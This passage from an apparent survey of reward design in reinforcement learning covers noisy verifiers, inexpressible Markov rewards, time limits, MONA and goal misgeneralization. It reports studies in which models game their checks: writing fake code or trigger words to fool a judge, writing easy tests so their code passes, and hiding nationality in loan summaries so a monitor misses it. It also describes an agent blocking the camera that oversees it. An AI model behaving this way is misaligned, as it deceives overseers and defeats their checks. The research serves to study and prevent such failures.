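In statistics, J is called Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In the simplest version of their analysis, it changes at the rate

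$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines whether the model gets better or worse. A lower J slows the improvement without reversing it. The agent can't learn to cause a random error, because no way of answering makes one more likely.

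Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs and randomly changing some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. Two passes through the training problems gave these results:

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
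| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as the analysis predicts. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, perhaps because most of the model's early answers were wrong, so the verifier had more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

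A larger model can tolerate a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. J was 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

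J doesn't fully predict the effect of random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found that tolerance for errors depends heavily on the model. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Some Qwen models improve even with completely random rewards, which J = 0 does not predict. The effect also depends on how the errors are spread. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose study is in the review, found that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although Lv and colleagues expected errors in individual answers to do little harm. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups lowered scores by less than 2 points.

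### Errors the agent can learn to trigger

Verifiers' mistakes usually follow patterns. A program that compares answers as text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a language model acting as judge may accept any answer that opens confidently. A model in training can learn to write answers in the form the program accepts, and to open confidently so that the judge accepts wrong answers.

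In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones. They trained a small Qwen model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 85.6%. When the verifier instead accepted half of all wrong answers at random, accuracy still reached 82.2%. When the verifier was correct except that it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result.

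When the trigger was "Certainly", the model ended at 64.3%. It learned to start with that word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. But once nearly every answer contained the trigger, nearly all of them earned a reward of 1, so the reward gave the model nothing more to learn from.

The outcome depends on how often the model produces the trigger before training and whether the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on another model with 51 three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the model's answers before training, usually in worse-than-average ones. When the verifier accepted any answer with that phrase, the model learned to repeat its instructions endlessly and ended at 2% correct. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of answers before training. The phrase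 disappeared during training, and the model reached 89% correct.

A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number. Accepting only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to miss consistently in one direction. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one on every second step.

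The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from Zhao and colleagues, who trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to reward phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

Such judges can look adequate when measured by their error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Cai, Wang and colleagues in which a rule-based checker for MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If the language-model judge's errors were random, a model could still learn from it, only more slowly. But if the model can find out what makes the judge accept a wrong answer, J no longer predicts the result of training.

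### What the judge cannot see

All these error rates depend on what the designers count as a right answer. A checker that looks only at the final number may be almost perfect if the designers care only about that number. If they also want sound reasoning, every lucky guess it accepts is a false positive. In *Cliff* (2026), a second model acts as a teacher and reviews the reasoning as well as the answer. The teacher agrees with an answer checker 85% to 90% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the checker accepts the answer but the teacher rejects the reasoning behind it.

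Reward can't penalise a fault the judge doesn't notice. If a judge can't tell a sound proof from a plausible but flawed one, both earn the same reward on average, and if flawed proofs are easier for the model to write, the reward won't discourage it from writing them. The earlier example of two designers with one reward function has the same problem, but here the designers may have known exactly what they wanted and lacked only a judge who could recognise it.

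The judge therefore limits what the model can learn from reward. Lv and colleagues trained language models to give helpful answers to open-ended questions, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, the language model trained with the 85% reward model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% reward model, and 25 points over the one trained with the 65% reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

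A judge that is good enough at the start may not stay good enough, because a model's mistakes become harder to spot as it improves. Zhou and colleagues, also in the review, had a verifier check answers from increasingly strong models without an answer key. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from the weakest model but only 17% of those from the strongest. They didn't train any models against this verifier, so it is unclear how much the effect matters during training.

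Even a better judge may score answers against an incomplete list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models on medical questions using a list of criteria for a good answer. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge. But when other judges compared answers without the list, they preferred those from the model before this training on 78.4% of the questions.

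## Are there intentions that no reward can express?

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers know exactly what they want, see everything the robot does, never make a mistake in scoring it, and can assign any number to any action in any state. Some clear instructions still can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the robot's current state and action, and not on what it did earlier. Researchers call this a *Markov* reward. It is the standard kind, and the +1 for picking up crumbs is an example.

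### Keep left or keep right

In every episode, the robot drives through two corridors where people walk towards it. The designers don't mind which side it keeps to, as long as it's the same side in both corridors. The robot's state records only which corridor it is in, and it visits each corridor once per episode whichever side it takes.

Let the rewards for keeping left and right be $a_L$ and $a_R$ in the first corridor and $b_L$ and $b_R$ in the second, with any discounting already included. The robot has four policies: always left, always right, and the two mixtures. Their returns satisfy

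$$(a_L+b_L)+(a_R+b_R)=(a_L+b_R)+(a_R+b_L)$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two consistent policies, and the right side adds up those of the two mixed ones. The totals are equal because they contain the same four numbers. If both consistent policies had higher returns than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers can rank the policies that way. For instance, a reward of 1 for keeping left in either corridor gives "always left" a return of 2, the mixed policies 1 each and "always right" 0, although the designers would be just as happy with "always right" as with "always left".

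They can still get a well-behaved robot by choosing the left, because a reward for the left makes "always left" the best policy. But they can't express that they don't care which side it is.

### Which tasks have a reward function?

The proof adapts an example from Abel and colleagues. In their setup, a designer, Alice, wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob, and can define it in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, all of which must earn more reward than every other policy. She can rank policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, for example by preferring those that reach a goal safely within thirty steps.

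For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that there is a task in at least one environment that no Markov reward can express. Some tasks still can't be expressed even if Alice can also choose the discount factor. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists. It first computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight. It does the same for the policy's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it by a single action. A policy's return is the sum of its weighted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward, so Alice's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the rewards. Linear programming then finds rewards that make the acceptable policies tie with each other and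 beat their neighbours by the widest margin. If the widest possible margin is zero, the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know Bob's environment before she can choose a reward function.

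How serious these results are depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the task is a single deterministic policy, a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal by giving 1 for the action it would take and 0 for any other. They nevertheless define a task as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

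### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

Under that stricter definition, Skalse and Abate find that a Markov reward mostly can't express three common kinds of intention. One is an intention with several aims. They prove that if a single reward can replace several separate rewards, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of them.

Suppose the robot has three cleaning routines. The first scores 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. The owners care about whichever room is dirtier, so they want the third. But with both weights set to 1, the routines total 10, 10 and 8. Raising a room's weight helps the routine that specialises in that room more than it helps the third, so no positive weights give the third the highest total.

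A person may also want to avoid risk, preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this caution when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both lead to the same choices between gambles. How much a cautious agent values a further gain depends on how much it has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state reveals it.

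The remaining kind concerns what the robot *could* do. "You should always be able to return to the start" tells the robot to avoid, say, a step that it can't climb back up, but it doesn't tell the robot to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can express a modal task, for example by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But if somebody installs a ramp next to the step, the penalty is wrong, and no single reward function covers all environments. Designers would have to work out which states to penalise again for each flat, although reinforcement learning is supposed to work where nobody has mapped the environment. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks of all three kinds, so an agent may still be able to learn a task that a Markov reward can't express.

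### What the reward hypothesis requires

Bowling and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask which preferences do fit a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The reward hypothesis then holds exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

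- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the designers prefer one or are indifferent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether this is always appropriate, since people may regard values such as happiness and justice as impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
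- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee that a number, the utility u, can represent how good each history is. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes it possible to split that number into a reward for each step. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, the utility must have the form

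$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount γ may differ from step to step, but unless it is zero, the earlier step can't change which of two futures is better. The corridor rule breaks this axiom because the designers prefer that the agent keep to the same side in the second corridor as it did in the first.

Some ordinary wishes break the other axioms. Suppose the owners want as many crumbs picked up as possible, provided the neighbours complain no more than once a day on average. A quiet routine picks up 5 crumbs and causes 1 complaint per day, and a loud one picks up 10 and causes 2. The owners prefer the quiet one because the loud one breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides each day whether the robot works or has the day off. The loud routine then averages 5 crumbs and 1 complaint per day, which is within the limit, while the quiet one averages only 2.5 crumbs,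 so the owners' preference reverses. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

Continuity also fails if the owners would accept no additional risk to the cat for any number of crumbs. With a penalty of 1,000,000 for hurting the cat, the robot should still accept an extra risk of one in two million to pick up one more crumb, because this adds only 0.5 to the expected penalty. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such a preference needs a reward with two parts. The agent first ranks its options by the probability of avoiding the disaster, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Under mild conditions, a single deterministic policy is still best from every starting state, as with ordinary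 rewards.

Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such strict priorities may be uncommon. Such priorities can also be stricter than the owners intended. Under them, if staying on its charger lowers the risk to the cat at all, the robot should never clean. A single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between deterministic policies, and a large enough penalty makes even that difference outweigh the crumbs.

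### Adding memory

The usual reply to the corridor proof is that the robot's state leaves out a relevant fact, which side the robot took in the first corridor. If the state includes this, the designers can give a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side in the second corridor. Both consistent policies then earn 1 and both mixed ones earn 0.

For any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it. The undiscounted sum of these rewards equals the utility of the whole history. But each reward may then depend on the entire history, and they note that a real agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Twenty two-way choices produce 1,048,576 possible histories, and a tabular Q-learner would need separate estimates for each.

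Designers can often manage with much less memory. A cautious agent may need only a running total of its rewards, an idea that *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops as stock augmentation. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), tracking this total also allows goals such as keeping it within a certain range. The reward machines described earlier track only which stage of a task the agent has reached. *FORM* (2025) extends them with a logic that can refer to whole groups of objects, such as any blue checkpoint. An agent can learn an unknown reward machine from its own experience, although this remains difficult for large tasks. In a more powerful design, the reward can depend on the whole trajectory so far, but *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) argues that this over-complicates the calculation.

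Language models already have some of this memory, because their state includes all the text so far. A rule such as "use British or American spelling, but don't mix them" is therefore easy to reward within one response. But suppose the developers want the model to pick one spelling for all its conversations and don't care which. If the reward scores each response separately, the conversations are like the two corridors, and the same proof applies.

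Even a reward that depends on the complete history can't, in general, express the noise limit or the absolute priority for the cat, because they violate the first four axioms. A record of where the robot has been also doesn't show whether it could get back.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence and its abilities, from perception to language, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The paper distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis. It assumes that a suitable reward can induce any behavior in principle, and argues that even a simple reward will produce general abilities in a rich environment. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to understand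 tides, persuade people to help, or found a pebble-collecting company.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that animals and people pursue many aims at once, such as food, water and company, and that their priorities shift with circumstances. Weighted sums rule out some compromises, as with the three cleaning routines. An agent that receives only the sum must also relearn when priorities change, whereas one that receives a separate reward for each aim can prepare for different priorities.

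Silver and colleagues regard learning with several rewards as a special case, whose solutions usually don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. Silver and colleagues also say that a single reward can represent risk. Skalse and Abate's theorem seems to contradict this, but it covers only Markov rewards, whereas Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history.

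The pebble example is not reassuring for a designer with a particular intention. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If they are right, a badly chosen reward could produce just as capable an agent as a well-chosen one.

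### Inexpressible or just hard to write down?

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a reward function can exist even if no one can design it. We could describe a squirrel as maximising some reward for survival, but that doesn't help us write a reward function that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

Most of the failures described so far are of this kind. The designers who forgot the vase needed only to add a penalty of 0.2, and a reward for summaries could have included a penalty for copying. Other wishes are easy to think of but hard to assign a number to. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others as saying that it is difficult to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

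The algorithm for finding rewards is little help here, because Alice has to give it a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. There are 81 deterministic policies with four states and three actions, and about 1.1 trillion on a grid of twenty squares with four directions of movement.

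## How do episode endings, time limits and available actions change what is learned?

Besides the reward function, designers choose when an episode ends, how heavily to discount later rewards, and what the agent can see and do. These choices can change what the agent learns even if the reward function stays the same.

Suppose the cleaning robot gets +1 for every step it keeps running and +10 for reaching its charger, which ends the episode. Circling the hall forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.95 that is 20, more than the 10 for docking, so the robot never docks. At 0.8 it is 5, so the robot goes straight to the charger.

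Now suppose the robot loses 1 per step, there is no discounting, and the charger is 50 steps away. Driving there scores −50 + 10 = −40. The robot is also next to a staircase, and a fall would destroy it and end the episode after one step. Falling scores −1, so the best policy is to drive off the top stair. The designers could add a penalty of more than 39 for falling, or they could leave the reward unchanged and let the episode continue after a fall. If the robot lies at the bottom of the stairs losing 1 per step until step 200, falling scores −200 and driving to the charger is better.

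Both examples combine a goal worth 10 with a constant reward per step. The constant matters only because the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. In a task that never ends, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

### When people give the rewards

Human trainers tend to add a positive constant of this kind without meaning to. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, analyzed data from 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. All but one had given more positive than negative reward in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could barely play. If a trainer's rewards around some loop average 0.5 per step, circling it forever earns a discounted total of 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, which may be more than the agent can get by finishing. Knox and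 Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem and studied it in six experiments. Their agents could look ahead using a known model of the task. In the simplest experiments the agents found nearly the best policy for the current reward, so failures there came from the objective and not from slow learning.

The first experiment reused feedback from 19 of the earlier trainers, who had trained agents to get an underpowered car up a hill by rocking it back and forth. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with various discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 agents ended up never reaching the top, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 did the same. The agents that never reached it typically collected more predicted human reward than the ones that succeeded.

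In the second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze by pressing one key for a reward of +1 and another for −1. Each robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and robots with higher discount factors reached the water less often. In 35 of the 42 cases, the person's rewards added up to a positive total around at least one loop in the maze.

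The third experiment, with 107 people, changed only what happened when the robot found the water. It now went back to the start and the task continued, so finishing no longer cut off its future rewards. The robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but those trained at 0.99 had learned more about the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successful robots at 0.99 found another way to the water, and none of those with discount factors below 0.9 did. An agent that considers only the next reward can learn which step to take, but not the goal the steps are meant to reach.

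The remaining experiments found limits to this solution. Many practical algorithms, including Q-learning, update their estimates mostly for situations near the agent's current one. With such an algorithm, robots in the continuing maze took a median of 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for robots that updated every estimate equally. Making the task continuing also no longer gave a clear advantage. In the car task, the continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 up, but performance was still poor above 0.9.

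The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. The continuing version with equal updates again did best. In the episodic version, the agent that was worse at maximising reward did better at the task, probably because it found fewer of the loops. The pit also rules out giving only negative rewards, because the robot would learn to jump in, as with the staircase.

### Running out of time

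Simulators usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Either the task really is over at that point, or the researchers just want to start a new episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent needs to treat these cases differently. In Q-learning, the value towards which an update moves the old estimate should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task is over} \\ r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a) & \text{if time merely ran out} \end{cases}$$

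where s′ is the state the agent has just entered. Suppose the cleaning robot moves from the kitchen into the dirty study on its last permitted step. If the task is over, the move was worth 0. If time merely ran out, it was worth 0.9, because the robot could have gone on to vacuum.

Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for 300 steps and let it see how much time was left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. When they treated the time limit as only an interruption, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for building environments, gives the example of a racing car. If crossing the finish line truly ends the episode, the car can take the last bend in a way that would make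 it crash just after the line.

Language models have a similar limit on the length of their answers. An answer that exceeds the limit is cut off before the end, so the verifier usually gives it a reward of 0. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens in which around 40% of answers were too long at the start of training. Some of them would have been correct if completed, and *DAPO* (2025) warns that penalising them can give the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was sound. One solution is to leave such answers out of the update. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), this helped when the limit was short but made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens.

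A cut-off can also teach a model to be brief without a length term in the reward function. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) does this on questions that the model already answers reliably, by truncating any answer that is far longer than the others and then rescoring it. If truncation removes the conclusion from one of eight correct answers and its reward drops to 0, its advantage under GRPO falls from 0 to −2.65, while the advantage of each of the other seven rises to +0.38.

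### Damage that disappears at the reset

The reset at the end of an episode repairs whatever the robot has broken. The robot whose brushes jam on broken china therefore has a reason to avoid the vase only if they jam before the episode ends. Suppose the brushes take 100 steps to jam and there is little discounting. In episodes of 50 steps, the simulator restores the vase and the brushes before the damage reduces the reward, so the robot takes the short route through the vase. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot would lose far more crumbs to jammed brushes than it would gain from the shortcut, so training favors the detour.

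*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats resets as burdensome interventions that undo a mistake, and points out that the finished policy has to work without them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an AI agent that uses software can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a file, sending an email or making a payment.

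Researchers can train an agent to reset itself. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting position. Without outside resets, a simulated robot trained this way learned to catch a ball in a cup, but one that only practised the catch did not.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Sometimes designers want an agent to ignore the future. A system that recommends news articles can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its readers, or by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. With a discount factor of 0, the later effects on readers should not count toward the return the system maximizes.

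Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this isn't always enough. They had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step but reduced reward on the next step by 1, so an agent that ignores the future should always defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0 did so. The researchers then trained populations of these agents, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best, and many populations learned to cooperate. Selection favored agents that gave up immediate reward for a larger later reward, even though each agent's own updates still ignored future reward.

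Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which used no population, also went wrong in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the higher rewards that follow cooperation. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that they didn't experience the results of their own actions, largely fixed the problem in this game but not in a simulated news recommender.

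An agent that ignores the future entirely is of little use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore add a judgement about the future to each step's reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, training favors the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. An action that sets up a later trick therefore earns no extra reward from the trick's success, unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

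Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for each step in both language-model tasks:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs scored well on them but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.
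- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor almost never caught it mentioning one. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the model's performance.
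- **Pushing blocks past a camera.** An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block, so that the episode continued and they could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, approval was computed by letting a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality, this time through the tone of the summary.

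MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the return that the best policy would earn from the next state. But an overseer who could supply that approval would already know how to do the task, as with ideal reward shaping.

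MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Both of their language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

### Leaving out an action or a sensor

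Designers can protect the flowerpots by leaving out the action that opens the balcony door. Unlike the penalty of −100 for pushing a pot off the balcony, this works in the real flat even if the simulator had no balcony.

Restricting an agent's actions thoroughly is hard, though. Farquhar and colleagues note that there are usually many ways to achieve the same outcome. For instance, a computer-using agent that is prevented from fully deleting a file might overwrite it with an empty one.

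Designers can also add an action. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives language-model agents the option to quit when a situation looks risky, using only a change to the prompt. If designers trained an agent with such an option and a reward of −1 per step, quitting immediately could be the best policy because it would stop the penalties, as falling down the stairs would if it ended the episode.

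Leaving out a sensor prevents the robot from basing its behavior on what the sensor would have detected. A robot that can't detect whether anyone is home can't learn to behave differently when it is alone. The loan task was meant to withhold nationality in the same way, but this failed because the model that wrote the summary had access to the nationality and could pass it on.

Leaving out a sensor can achieve an intention that a Markov reward can't express, such as having a robot keep to the same side in two corridors, with either side acceptable. If the corridors look identical to the robot, and it always does the same thing in situations that look the same, it will keep to the same side in both without any reward.

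### Is this a separate channel?

Some of these choices are part of the objective, because we can translate them into rewards or rules of the environment. Ending an episode is the same as moving the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. A discount factor of 0.95 gives the same expected return as no discounting with a 5% chance that the episode ends after each step. On this view, the reward function alone does not fully state the goal, and the designers of the robot that circles the hall specified the wrong objective. Krueger and colleagues also count the learning algorithm as part of the specification, because it influences which means an agent uses to reach its goal.

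Other choices are harder to express as rewards. No Markov reward can replace the missing sensor in the corridors, and a penalty that never applies in training can't replace a missing action. In these cases, information about what the designers want reaches the robot without passing through the reward.

A setting can also affect behavior without conveying anyone's wishes. Gymnasium applies time limits to its environments by default, and Pardo and colleagues found that agents in common benchmarks treated such limits as true endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, notes that researchers often overlook this choice or fail to document it, although it affects the final policy. A robot that dives at the end of its run may have learned to do so because of a default time limit that its designers never considered.

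## How does the choice of training situations carry intent?

The cleaning robot could learn to go to the study instead of finding crumbs because crumbs appeared only in the study during simulation. If the designers add some episodes with crumbs in the kitchen, a robot that always heads for the study will miss out on reward, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A reward function distinguishes between two goals only in situations where they call for different behavior, so the choice of training situations helps determine which goal the robot learns.

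### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen before. A program generates the levels, so new ones are easy to produce. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle on the way is fatal.

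Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had worked in every training level and was apparently easier to learn than looking for a coin.

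An agent that runs right will still bump into many coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The trained agent kept running after it had passed a coin, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin at test time, and doing it in more levels helped more. The coin doesn't have to move far. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

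Other games needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner, it learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though it sometimes missed reward as a result.

It isn't always obvious which goal designers should expect an agent to learn. In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Designers could have used the same training whether they wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, so its preference for color must have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

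An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a useful step towards the intended goal. In one game, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

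Even two parts of one agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic, the network that predicts returns, gave high values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 tests. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though both were trained on the same rewards.

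### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Designers usually can't list every shortcut in advance, so they might train on a wide random mix of levels and hope it contains enough exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can fail. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall well short of the best return for the intended goal. In the cheese maze, these are mostly the levels with the cheese away from the corner.

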